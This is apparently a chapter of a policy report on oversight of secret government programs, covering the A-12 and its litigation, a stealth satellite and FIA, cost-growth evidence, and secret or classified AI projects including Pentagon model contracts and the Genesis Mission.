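Both appropriations committees and the House intelligence committee supported the program, so ignorance alone does not explain its survival. Wyden said that the administration had requested the money, the appropriators had already provided it and the House wanted to keep it. In *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived*, Starks (2007) reported a complaint from Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, that appropriators had funded the program even though authorization bills withheld the money. His complaint does not fit the final bill for fiscal 2005, which authorized the program in full despite the Senate committee's opposition.

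Committees with the same information can reasonably disagree. In Democracy Now!'s *Senate Democrats Protest Top Secret Spy Satellite Project*, Richelson said that unmanned aircraft, which the Senate committee reportedly favored, might replace some satellites and save money but would be exposed to air defenses. Secrecy did more damage to debate outside the committees. Wyden had to urge other senators to request a briefing on a program they were about to vote on. Aftergood pointed out that the contractors who stood to benefit had clearances and could lobby for the program, while outside critics could not examine it. Speaking publicly was also risky. Republican leaders considered disciplining the senators who did, and the NRO asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation into the press disclosures.

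Lewis's *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold* quotes a Washington Post report that in 2005 Negroponte used his new budget powers as intelligence director to review the stealth satellite alongside the Future Imagery Architecture. He cancelled the Architecture's optical satellites that September, but the stealth program continued.

His successor, Mike McConnell, ended it. In a speech on workplace diversity on June 19, 2007, McConnell said he had just killed a multibillion-dollar program, but he would not say which one. The Associated Press separately confirmed that it was the stealth satellite, in a story Fox News carried as *Spy chief kills costly secretive satellite program*. Officials told The New York Times that McConnell had judged the program not worth the cost, according to a summary of *Spy Director Ends Program on Satellites* (Mazzetti, 2007).

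By then Donald Rumsfeld, who had supported the program as Secretary of Defense, had left office, and the House intelligence committee had reportedly shifted money away from it. Heather Wilson, a senior Republican on that committee, said most people involved had reached the same conclusion at about the same time, based on cost, schedule and performance. Wyden had raised the cost problem two and a half years earlier.

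Peter Hoekstra, the committee's top Republican, doubted that the program had ended. He said its allies in Congress could revive it and the White House had not yet sent a budget reflecting the change. He also asked what would replace it, how long that would take and what it would cost. An overseer who hears that a secret program has ended should ask the same questions and check whether its contractors have received termination notices.

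### What the A-12 money bought

Cheney gave the Navy until January 4, 1991, to show why he should not cancel the A-12. The contractors were almost two years late and spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the government converted the fixed-price contract into one that reimbursed their costs, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in the case, published by FindLaw. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* records that Cheney declined to recommend that the President grant extraordinary relief. On January 7 the Navy terminated the contract for default.

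Two GAO officials, Math and Hathaway (1991), in *Information on the A-12 Default Termination*, set out the government's spending:

| A-12 money | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Appropriated through fiscal 1991 | 6.74 |
| Spent by February 25, 1991 | 2.97 |
| Part spent on research and support outside the main contract | About 0.3 |
| Part paid to the contractors for six accepted reviews | 1.33 |
| Part paid to the contractors for work not yet accepted | 1.35 |

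Most of the appropriation was therefore still unspent. The Navy proposed moving $1.8 billion of it to other aircraft programs and $137.5 million to the AX, the planned replacement for the A-12.

The government received no aircraft for the money it had spent. It owned the data from the six reviews and from more than 2,700 other reporting requirements, which GAO said filled about 125 file-cabinet drawers. The contractors had finished almost all the engineering drawings and about 85 percent of the tools. They had made enough of some parts for the first 14 aircraft, but the Navy had not accepted any of this work. Navy officials doubted that the A-12's design studies would make another stealth aircraft much cheaper, because the studies were so specific to that plane.

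On February 5 the Navy demanded that the contractors repay $1.35 billion. Officials had first put the figure at $1.9 billion, apparently because of a calculation error. The contractors asked to postpone payment, and the Navy agreed the same day. Interest would accrue at 8⅜ percent, or about $113 million in the first year.

In April the Pentagon still had not given GAO enough access to check whether the companies could not pay. GAO's *Deferment Actions Associated With the A-12 Aircraft* (1991) later found that the Pentagon had not documented its analysis but that its decision to defer the debt was reasonable. Immediate repayment could have endangered a company that was also building other major weapons. The debt was the largest the Pentagon deferred for a contractor between 1980 and 1991, according to GAO's *Defense Procurement* (1992).

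### Default or convenience

The government can end a contract for default when the contractor fails to do what it promised, or seems certain to fail. It can also end a contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

After terminating a contract for default, the government generally pays only for what it has accepted. On the A-12, that meant the six reviews, plus the cost of protecting secret material left at the plants. After a termination for convenience, the contractor can normally recover its costs so far, the cost of closing down and a reasonable profit on the work done. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* explains that the contractor generally cannot recover the profit it expected to make on the remaining work. If a court finds a default termination improper, it will typically treat the termination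 as one for convenience.

If the contractor was going to lose money on the job, the government can reduce the payment. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

Adjusted costs = costs so far × (contract price ÷ expected cost of the whole job)

The A-12 contractors had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.69 billion. A rough calculation, using the $4.78 billion ceiling as the price and ignoring closing-down costs, shows how much the dispute was worth:

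| Type of termination | Who would owe money |
|---|---|
| Default | Contractors repay $1.35 billion |
| Convenience, with the Navy's $7.5 billion forecast | Contractors repay about $0.2 billion |
| Convenience, with the contractors' $5.4 billion forecast | Government pays about $0.75 billion more |
| Convenience, with no adjustment for a loss | Government pays about $1.2 billion more |

The amount owed depended on more than the type of termination. Under the Navy's forecast, even a termination for convenience would have left neither side owing the other much, so a court also had to decide what the aircraft would have cost and why.

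### The lawsuit and the secrets of stealth

A week before the termination, the contractors had filed a claim for $1.4 billion. They blamed the Navy for delays and a flawed acquisition strategy, and argued that the job was commercially impossible. Their main argument was that the government had withheld its "superior knowledge" of stealth. The federal appeals court for contract cases recognizes a rule that the government may not silently withhold information that is vital to the job and hard to discover elsewhere, or mislead a contractor about it.

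The argument was plausible because the Air Force already had two stealth aircraft, the F-117A and the B-2. If the Air Force had learned how to design and manufacture them, and the Navy had kept that knowledge from the A-12 team, the delays might be excusable. A court would have to determine what the government knew in the 1980s and whether that knowledge would have helped.

After the companies sued in 1991, the government gave ten members of their legal team access to the F-117A and B-2 programs and let four of them see the most sensitive parts. In March 1993, to block questions about other stealth work, the acting Secretary of the Air Force invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The same month, a former Navy official's testimony revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know. Copies of the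 supposedly unclassified transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. More secrets came out at another deposition in July.

The trial court then stopped the inquiry into superior knowledge. The judge thought both sides could make a persuasive case but that any ruling "would be a sham" with so many important facts hidden. The rest of the lawsuit went on for years:

| Year | Court | Decision |
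|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Trial court | Treated the termination as one for convenience and awarded the contractors $1.2 billion |
| 1999 | Appeals court | Reversed that decision |
| 2001 | Trial court | Upheld the default termination after a six-week trial |
| 2003 | Appeals court | Reversed again, but agreed that state secrets barred the stealth defense |
| 2007 | Trial court | Found the contractors in default again |
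| 2009 | Appeals court | Agreed |
| 2011 | Supreme Court | Set aside the 2009 decision |

The appeals court had relied on *United States v. Reynolds*, a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed on a military test flight. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court excluded the secret evidence and let the case continue. Under that approach, the A-12 contractors lost their main defense while the government could still demand its money.

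A unanimous Supreme Court rejected this result in *General Dynamics v. United States*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that whether anyone deserves relief depends on both the claim and the defense to it, so if secrecy prevents a court from deciding a plausible defense, the court should not enforce the claim either. He drew on *Totten v. United States*, a 19th-century case in which the Court refused to hear a dispute over a spy's pay under a secret contract.

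The parties would therefore stay where they were when the suit began. The government argued that this left the contractors in default and owing money, but Scalia said it meant that each side kept the money and property it held. Under this outcome, which the Court called "rough, very rough, equity", the contractors kept the $1.35 billion but did not get the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the government's payments.

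The government worried that contractors would invent similar defenses to provoke it into claiming secrecy. Scalia answered that a contractor would need enough evidence to make the defense plausible, and that companies wanting future contracts had good reason not to invent one. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon would have struggled to punish suppliers it needed. It had deferred the A-12 debt partly to avoid losing them.

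The ruling favors whoever holds the disputed money when the lawsuit begins. This gives a contractor on a secret program a reason to seek large early payments and the government a reason to hold payments until it receives something useful. Scalia suggested that the parties negotiate the timing and size of progress payments with this in mind. He left open whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge, especially when the contract listed what the government would share.

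### The settlement and the loss

In January 2014 the companies settled for $400 million in goods and services, and the government paid nothing on their claims. Boeing, which had acquired McDonnell Douglas, agreed to supply three EA-18G electronic warfare aircraft and a credit on its existing contract for them. General Dynamics gave the Navy a credit toward a destroyer. Congress had to pass a special law to let the Navy accept payment in this form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014). At one point about 60 lawyers worked on the case full time.

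Nextgov's *Navy Finally Gets a Refund on Canceled 1991 Stealth Attack Aircraft Project* (2013) put the credits in that law at $198 million from each company. Nextgov also reported that the companies had lost in court and owed the Navy $1 billion, but the Supreme Court had set that judgment aside.

Both sides lost heavily. The contractors spent $3.88 billion, received $2.69 billion and gave back $400 million, which left them about $1.6 billion out of pocket. The government's net payment on the contract was about $2.3 billion. These shares happen to be close to the 60/40 split in the contract's original sharing formula. The figures leave out interest, inflation, legal costs and anything either side saved by reusing A-12 parts.

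Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said the litigation had saved the Navy billions of dollars. That may be fair compared with the contractors' full demands, which included more than $1 billion plus interest. But the Navy recovered less than a third of the $1.35 billion it had demanded, and after 23 years of inflation the money was worth much less.

The Navy also had to keep its old A-6s flying. In 1991 it expected to buy at least 120 more sets of replacement wings for about $2 billion, and the A-12's cancellation accounted for roughly half of that. Subcontractors had no claim against the government and had to pursue the companies that had hired them.

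### What to settle before the contract

Both programs needed stopping conditions, which are tests written before the contract award that suspend a program unless a named official decides to continue it. For the A-12, a stopping condition could have barred the Navy from ordering production aircraft while an independent cost forecast was above the ceiling price. That would have blocked the order of May 31, 1990. The stealth satellite's conditions should have included a regular comparison with other systems and a test of whether outside experts could track it. A cost limit alone would not have been enough, because the Senate committee also thought the satellite was less needed than before.

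Strict conditions can also end good programs too early. Richelson noted that some satellite systems succeeded only after repeated failures. Suspending a program is therefore safer than canceling it automatically, if the official who lifts the suspension must give the committees a reason and a new limit.

The parties should also agree on a forum with the security clearances to hear disputes. Giving the A-12 lawyers clearances was not enough, because the relevant facts were spread across programs that neither legal team could access. A neutral technical examiner with access to every related program might work better. The examiner would report only whether the government had held useful knowledge that the contractor lacked. The losing side would have to accept a finding it could not fully check, and even a short answer might reveal something about another program. Listing in the contract what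 information the government will share would at least narrow the dispute.

Ownership of unfinished work should be settled before anyone stops paying for it. In April 1991 GAO told Congress that the government had title to the A-12's unfinished parts, tools and materials because it had made progress payments on them. By July Navy officials said the government had rights to the work but did not own it, and a Navy lawyer had concluded that the contractors also had an interest in it. One contract clause gave the government title until the contractors repaid the money, while another let the government demand delivery at an agreed price.

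Meanwhile, the AX office wanted to buy some of the property, including computer models for planning attacks and a facility for measuring an aircraft's radar reflection, but did not get the $200 million it had planned to use. The contractors transferred some items to other Navy aircraft programs and planned to sell others. The Navy did not tell them to get approval first until June 1991. They eventually agreed to hand over the proceeds, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992), but the government never made an inventory of the assets or looked for other users because the job was too large.

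That inventory would have been much easier to compile as the work went along. With each progress payment, the contractor could list the parts, tools and data it covered, where they were, who could see them and what they would be worth if the program ended that day. The Navy would have seen from the last figure that its $1.35 billion of unfinished work had little value outside the A-12. The contract should also specify who pays to store or destroy secret material after cancellation, since neither side can simply sell it for scrap.

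## Working out how much of the loss secrecy explains

Both official inquiries into the A-12 named classification as an obstacle to oversight. Secrecy may not have caused the loss, though, because satellites that Congress funded openly have also cost double their estimates. An investigator of a failed secret program therefore has to ask whether the same program, with the same contractor and contract, would have failed in the open. Nobody can rerun the program, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

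### Three answers

One answer is that secrecy allows waste to go unchecked. In *Pentagon Budget Goes Black* (2005), Steven Kosiak of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said that the Pentagon and Congress typically oversee classified programs less closely, and that this had contributed to cost growth and poor performance in several of them, including the A-12. Eddington, a former CIA analyst who sued the Defense Department for records of a failed surveillance project, makes a stronger claim in *State sanctioned secrecy* (2020). He argues that an agency with the power to keep an audit of itself secret will use that power to hide bad management.

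Others think secrecy is incidental to the losses. They argue that companies bid low to win contracts, program offices promise too much to get funding, and managers start building before the technology is ready, whether or not the program is classified. The Young panel, which found these problems in both military and intelligence satellite programs, comes closest to this position.

Some people who built secret systems believe secrecy helped. Alan Brown, Lockheed's first manager for the F-117 stealth aircraft, said he was spared the usual contracting and paperwork and that the Air Force monitored him with six officers, "which was delightful". Dennis Fitzgerald, then deputy director of the NRO, argued similarly about his agency's early years in a journal issued by its Center for the Study of National Reconnaissance (2005). Because the NRO was covert, he wrote, it could build a margin into its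 budgets and spend money to fix problems without explaining itself to Congress.

With few people watching, a small team may design an aircraft faster, but a bad forecast in the same program may also go uncorrected for a year. Kosiak himself called the record of classified programs "mixed" and counted the F-117 and the B-2 bomber among the successes.

### An open program with the same faults

The Space Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High), which detects missile launches by their heat, is a close counterpart to the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA). The Pentagon began it in 1996, three years before FIA, with publicly disclosed funding and Lockheed Martin as the main contractor.

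Its budget went wrong in much the same way as FIA's. According to GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2006), the program office and the Air Force's cost agency both estimated in 1996 that the system would cost about $5.6 billion. The program office later cut its estimate to $3.6 billion, counting on savings from Total System Performance Responsibility, the policy that also left much of FIA's supervision to its contractor. By 2005 the estimate was $10.2 billion, for three satellites instead of five. The total cost per satellite had roughly tripled, from $1.1 billion to $3.4 billion in constant dollars.

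The contractor saved money at first by using far fewer systems engineers than similar programs needed and by dropping important design checks. The resulting flaws were discovered when components failed in testing. The spacecraft grew 59 percent heavier and its payload 44 percent heavier, so the program had to abandon its chosen commercial spacecraft and develop a custom one.

An outside team that examined SBIRS High in 2001 and 2002 concluded that the program had entered development too early, that officials had underestimated the engineering, and that management had then broken down. A budget decision made above the program also did some of the damage. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) reports that in 1998 the Air Force delayed the main satellites by two years to pay for other priorities, and that the delay was one reason managers spent 25 of the first 60 months replanning.

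Being open did bring SBIRS High more scrutiny. In late 2001 officials found that the cost per unit could rise by 70 percent, which triggered a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law. In May 2002 the Pentagon certified that the program was essential and its new estimates reasonable, then restructured it. GAO warned publicly in October 2003 that the program had passed its critical design review with only half of its drawings finished, when good practice called for 90 percent. The Pentagon's acquisition board examined the program that December. Two years later SBIRS High had a second Nunn-McCurdy review.

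Openness did not keep down the cost of SBIRS High. The first of its main satellites did not reach orbit until 2011, although the original plan had the whole system in place by 2004. Openness did not expose the problems sooner either. Congressional staff heard about FIA's overrun less than three years after the contract award, whereas the Pentagon took nearly five years to acknowledge the scale of the problem on SBIRS High. The government also cancelled FIA's optical satellites but let SBIRS High continue, which may have been right because the older warning satellites needed replacing.

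SBIRS High was not unusual. GAO studied six open space programs and found that officials had made similar optimistic assumptions in most of them:

| Assumption | Programs affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Critical technology would be ready in time | 5 |
| Suppliers would stay available and stable | 5 |
| Handing management to the contractor would save money | 4 |
| The satellite would not gain weight | 4 |
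| Requirements would not grow | 3 |

*Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) examines six Air Force programs with very large overruns. In three of them, decision-makers had independent estimates well above the figures they used for the budget. For a new weather satellite system, they relied on the program office's estimate of $7.2 billion instead of an independent estimate of $8.8 billion. The cost reached $11.4 billion, for four satellites instead of six. Lorell, Leonard and Doll advise planners to distrust claims that a new approach will make a system much cheaper than its predecessors. FIA's planners made this kind of claim.

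These findings make it hard to blame secrecy for FIA's low budget or weak supervision. They don't rule out that secrecy made the program somewhat worse, since no two satellite systems are alike.

GAO's study also shows that officials can lack cost information even when a program isn't secret. The contracts for two of the unclassified programs, a launch system and a set of navigation satellites, did not entitle the government to some of the contractors' cost reports. Analysts on those programs were in much the same position as Gary Christle, the Pentagon cost analyst who could not see the A-12's figures until March 1990.

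Secrecy can also harm programs that are not secret. Some estimators told GAO that people working on unclassified satellites did not usually have access to relevant classified data. They thought the Air Force needed the NRO's cost databases, because the NRO builds satellites of similar complexity at a similar cost per pound. An unclassified program may therefore start with a poor cost estimate because its estimators lack access to the best evidence.

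### How much cost growth is normal

An overrun is evidence against secrecy only if it is larger than open programs usually suffer. The Institute for Defense Analyses, or IDA, a research center that works for the Pentagon, calculated average growth in unit cost for 151 major programs. It grouped them by when they entered full development and by whether defense money was tight at the time:

| Fiscal years | Defense funding | Programs | Average growth in unit cost |
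|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | Tight | 42 | 35 percent |
| 1981–1986 | Generous | 35 | 12 percent |
| 1987–2002 | Tight | 55 | 53 percent |
| 2003–2007 | Generous | 19 | 7 percent |

The pattern probably arises because a program has to look cheap to get into the budget when money is short. The A-12 and FIA contracts both date from the third period, when the average was 53 percent. FIA's estimate rose by at least two thirds, which is worse than average but not remarkable. Choosing a more experienced company might not have helped much. Average cost growth on major development contracts from fiscal 1994 to 2011 was 46 percent for Boeing and 42 percent for Lockheed Martin, according to a Pentagon study reported in Defense Daily's *DoD Study*.

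The A-12's overrun was more unusual. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An analysis of cost overruns in the development of the Navy's A-12* (McKsymick, 1995), compared the aircraft with 58 other development contracts and found that its overrun at termination exceeded those of 97 percent of the others. McKsymick found no difference between the overruns on fixed-price and cost-type contracts, so he considered it unproven that the fixed-price contract had contributed to the failure. The ceiling price could still have discouraged honest forecasts, because two contractors with the same overrun may admit it at different times.

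Abba's figure for April 2000, an overrun of 5.5 percent on the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts, makes the A-12 look worse still, but it needs some unpacking. Abba gives an overrun of $3.0 billion on contracts worth $84.8 billion that were 60 percent complete. That is only 3.5 percent of their full value. The 5.5 percent appears to be the overrun so far as a share of the money spent so far:

3.0 ÷ (0.60 × 84.8 + 3.0) = 5.6 percent

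For the A-12 in April 1990, the same calculation gives 459 ÷ 1,950, or about 24 percent, when little more than a third of the work was done. The comparison slightly favors the later contracts, because they came after the reforms that the A-12 prompted.

Abba's 5.5 percent and IDA's 53 percent differ mostly because they measure different things. A contract overrun is the excess over the contract's current budget, which rises whenever the government adds work or agrees to a new baseline. IDA measures unit cost growth from the original plan, and its figure includes the effect of buying fewer units. A defender who cites a secret program's small contract overrun and a critic who cites its large program overrun can both be correct.

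An exceptional overrun still does not show that secrecy caused it. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programs that had extreme cost growth with four that had little, and found that the six tended to be much larger, more complex and more difficult. The A-12 was a large program, and its contractors lacked experience with its materials. It might have ranked near the top of McKsymick's list even without secrecy.

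### Secret programs that worked and others that failed

The government has disclosed enough other secret programs to test the claim that small hidden teams do better:

| Program | Planned cost | Final or last known cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA, the first photographic spy satellite | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Returned film in August 1960 after 12 straight failures |
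| F-117 stealth aircraft | Development budget not disclosed | Development 53 percent over; $42.6 million for each of 59 aircraft | Entered service in 1983, almost a year late |
| TSSAM stealth cruise missile | $8.9 billion for 9,050 missiles | $13.7 billion forecast for 4,156 missiles | Cancelled in December 1994 |
| Trailblazer, a system for sifting intercepted communications | $280 million for the first large contract | At least $696 million; press estimate of $1.2 billion | One failed prototype and a few tools |

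Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) describes several reasons unrelated to classification for the success of the F-117, the favorite example of people who think secrecy helps. Lockheed flew the F-117 31 months after receiving the development contract, but it had already flown two smaller stealth demonstrators under a program with $20 million of government money and $10 million of its own. It then took the engines from the F/A-18, the navigation system from the B-52 and the flight-control computers from the F-16, so its engineers could concentrate on stealth.

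Secrecy also slowed the F-117. Each worker needed a clearance, which took several months. Those still waiting worked in a shop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed no secrets. Ben Rich, who ran the project for Lockheed, said of the clearances, "It held us back." Secrecy had also almost kept Lockheed out of the project. When the Pentagon's research agency asked for stealth fighter proposals in 1974, it did not invite the company, whose earlier work on avoiding radar was secret. Lockheed could bid only after the CIA let it disclose some of that work.

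Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996), in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, set out to test the argument that secret programs buy weapons more efficiently. They recommended that other programs copy the F-117 program by giving the program office more authority and putting very few performance requirements in the contract, both of which an open program can do. SBIRS High, by contrast, had more than 12,600 requirements. The F-117 program gave the extra authority to a government office, whereas on SBIRS High and FIA the government gave much of that authority to the contractor.

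Smith and colleagues added that this approach needs considerable trust between the contractor and the agencies. The A-12 program shows the risk, since its manager had the authority to choose a forecast and reported a low one to superiors.

CORONA is a different kind of success, because a rule that stopped programs after repeated failures would have ended it long before its first film came back. Fitzgerald credits the Eisenhower administration's tolerance for failure and its urgent need for pictures of the Soviet Union. Secrecy may have made patience easier, because the public did not understand what had failed. But NRO veterans disagree about what made the early programs work. Robert Kohler, whom the agency honored as a pioneer of the field, credited rivalry between the Air Force and CIA programs, while Fitzgerald thought the competition that mattered was between contractors. CORONA and FIA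 were both secret, so secrecy can't be the main reason one worked and the other didn't.

The Pentagon began TSSAM in secret in 1986 as a low-cost missile for the Army, Navy and Air Force. By 1994 the price per missile had risen from $728,000 to more than $2 million, according to GAO's *Missile Development* (1995), partly because the services planned to buy fewer than half as many. Only 13 of 22 flight tests succeeded, and the causes of failure included ordinary manufacturing faults such as a loose screw and a pinched wire. Cost growth is also common in missile programs. Either the total cost or the unit cost had risen in all 12 programs examined in GAO's *Tactical Missile Acquisitions*.

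TSSAM is more useful as evidence about stopping a program. In October 1993 GAO advised against starting production on schedule, and that fall the House Appropriations Committee cited a GAO report when it urged cancellation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Secretary of Defense announced the cancellation about 14 months after GAO's warning. Public reporting probably helped end the program, although defense budgets were also shrinking and the military threat had changed.

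Trailblazer best supports the view that secrecy shelters waste. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, launched the project in 1999. According to the Baltimore Sun's *Report criticizes project's oversight*, the initial plan had more than 1,000 priority items, and the project grew as it passed through three NSA divisions. The agency's inspector general reported in 2003 that the NSA had managed and overseen its contractors inadequately and had overpaid them. GAO found the same failings in unclassified programs.

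Secrecy delayed the reckoning. SpaceWar's *Analysis NSA Intel System Over Budget* noted that neither the NSA nor the Senate intelligence committee would say how large the overrun was. A Pentagon inspector general's report of December 2004 supported employees' complaints of waste, but the public did not see it until years later. By then the Justice Department had prosecuted Thomas Drake, an NSA official, under the Espionage Act. POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* reported that most of those charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors. A prosecution like that gives other employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

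The $696 million covers October 2001 to September 2005, and the NSA disclosed it only when Eddington's lawsuit was heading for trial. Eddington also says that Congress directed the NSA to deploy a cheaper system called ThinThread more widely and that the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, refused. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) explains that Hayden refused because his advisers worried that ThinThread's collection of Americans' communications would be a problem, even though the system masked them. If Eddington's account is right, some overseers knew enough to choose an alternative but could not make the agency adopt it.

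### Why the known cases mislead

No published study appears to compare cost growth in secret programs with cost growth in similar open ones. The disclosed cases can't substitute for such a study, because the public usually learns of a secret program through a scandal or a celebration of its success. Programs that finish slightly late and over budget tend to stay secret.

Suppose two agencies, Fir and Hazel, each run 100 secret programs. Fir has few failures, but its employees talk to reporters, while Hazel has many failures and keeps them secret.

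| | Fir | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 30 |
| Triumphs | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary results | 80 | 60 |
| Failures the public hears of | 8 | 4 |
| Triumphs the public hears of | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary programs the public hears of | 4 | 8 |
| Failure rate among known programs | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| True failure rate | 10 percent | 30 percent |

Hazel fails three times as often as Fir, but it looks twice as good when judged only by the known cases. An outsider who doesn't know how programs come to light cannot tell whether the disclosed failures overstate or understate the problem.

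The real cases became public in ways that fit this pattern. Representative Les Aspin asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to review the A-12 in October 1990, after the overrun had become known. Most people heard of the stealth satellite only because the senators who opposed it had failed to stop it.

Celebrating a secret program distorts the record in the other direction. After confirming the F-117's existence in November 1988, officials presented it as a model program and credited the light oversight. *The Black Jet*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Rich as saying that Lockheed had made it operational "in record time". The 53 percent growth in development costs became public later, after the Air Force reported it to a Senate subcommittee. Lessons drawn from the F-117 in the first few years were therefore based on an incomplete and overly favorable account.

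Open programs have much better data. RAND keeps a database drawn from the Selected Acquisition Reports, the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on its largest programs. Leonard and Wallace (2014), in *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth*, used such reports to trace the Air Force's cost growth mainly to three space programs and the F-35A fighter. This finding is a reason not to assume that the biggest overruns are hidden, but it doesn't cover programs whose figures stay classified.

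A cleared research team could do a similar study of secret programs. It would need a list of every secret program begun in a given period, including those that ended quietly. It would then match each with an open program of the same type, size and starting date, and measure both from their first approved estimates. Without matching, the team could mistake the effect of difficulty for the effect of secrecy, because secret programs may attempt harder things. The team could publish the averages without naming any program. GAO or the Pentagon's cost office would be well suited to do the study, provided that the officials who control access did not also choose the sample.

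### What secrecy kept from whom

Until someone does that study, the best method is to identify what was kept secret in each case and ask whether the people who weren't told could have changed the outcome.

| Case | What they did not have | Who did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| NRO reserves | The total across all programs | Congress and the Director of Central Intelligence |
| FIA | A written account of compartmented problems | Congressional committees and Pentagon reviewers |
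| A-12 | The contractors' cost reports | Christle's office, until March 1990 |

Secrecy's role is clearest in the case of the NRO's reserves, because Congress cut the agency's funds soon after learning of the reserves. The agency's separate accounting systems also contributed to the problem.

Secrecy does not explain most of the loss on FIA. The NRO managers who signed the contract were best placed to prevent the failure, and they had a realistic estimate and knew the program was risky. Fuller briefings might have led the committees to demand a bigger budget sooner. But the committees kept funding FIA for three years after they heard of the overrun, and the Pentagon kept SBIRS High going even though much the same information about it was public. Secrecy added to the loss most clearly through the compartmented additions that the Senate's auditors said had raised costs without benefit. Nobody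 has published what those additions cost, so their share of the loss is unknown.

The A-12 falls in between. If Christle's office had read the cost reports from the beginning, it could probably have raised the alarm by July 1989, when a Navy analyst first saw costs passing the ceiling. That would have been eight months earlier, and well before the Navy ordered production aircraft. It is less certain that anyone would have listened, since senior officials rejected the comptroller's warning that October.

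The delay after the contractors' admission in June 1990 was almost as long, lasting seven months until the termination. The companies were spending $120 million to $150 million a month by the end, and seven months at that rate comes to between $840 million and $1.05 billion. Secrecy does not explain that spending, because by then everyone with the power to stop the program knew about the overrun.

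Christle's lack of access doesn't explain why the aircraft was overweight and late either, but a different kind of secrecy might. The contractors claimed that the government had withheld vital knowledge of stealth, and no court ever settled that claim. If they were right, secrecy damaged the design itself and accounts for much more of the loss than a late warning does.

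## Which secret AI projects exist or are proposed, and who would pay

The government ordered and paid for the A-12 and the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA) from the start. Private companies developed the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, with investors' money, and the Pentagon now pays to use them on its classified networks. As of early December 2026, the government has not disclosed any secret project to develop its own frontier model. That is weak evidence that none exists, because officials may deny the existence of an unacknowledged program to anyone without access to it.

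The cost of AI infrastructure is better evidence, at least against the existence of a very large secret project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cited forecasts that the biggest cloud computing companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. A secret project that spent a quarter as much would use more than half of the $131.9 billion requested for all national and military intelligence in fiscal 2027. A smaller project, such as adapting a company's model to analyze intercepted messages, could easily fit within a classified budget line.

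### Commercial models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, for a combined maximum of $800 million. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its contract notice.

The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to military intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Biddle's employer, The Intercept, had to sue for the contract documents. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which included only OpenAI's contract for work on classified networks.

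On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on those networks: SpaceX (now including xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in a July letter to the Secretary of Defense that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed any lawful operational use. She asked for the full terms and for the reasons the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She did not directly ask what the agreements cost in any of her ten questions, though the full terms should include prices.

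Anthropic was not on the list. It had insisted on contract terms limiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The two sides were still in court in September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying it was a mistake to have relied on a single model.

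The Pentagon could switch to alternatives within months because rival companies had already paid to develop them. The NRO had no such fallback when FIA ran into trouble, and a single national AI project might not have one either.

### How open the Genesis Mission is

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and government data. The Department of Energy runs it. Much of it is public, although people often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The department chose the mission's first projects from applications sent from all 50 states, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports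 that it had selected 297 projects by October. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put that month's twelve second-phase awards at $159 million, an average of about $13 million.

The request for money is also public, and Congress has so far refused much of it. The administration asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) says the money would have come from unspent balances under the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in November the Senate committee's draft allowed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy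 Department offices. Congress has not settled on a figure, so the department is operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

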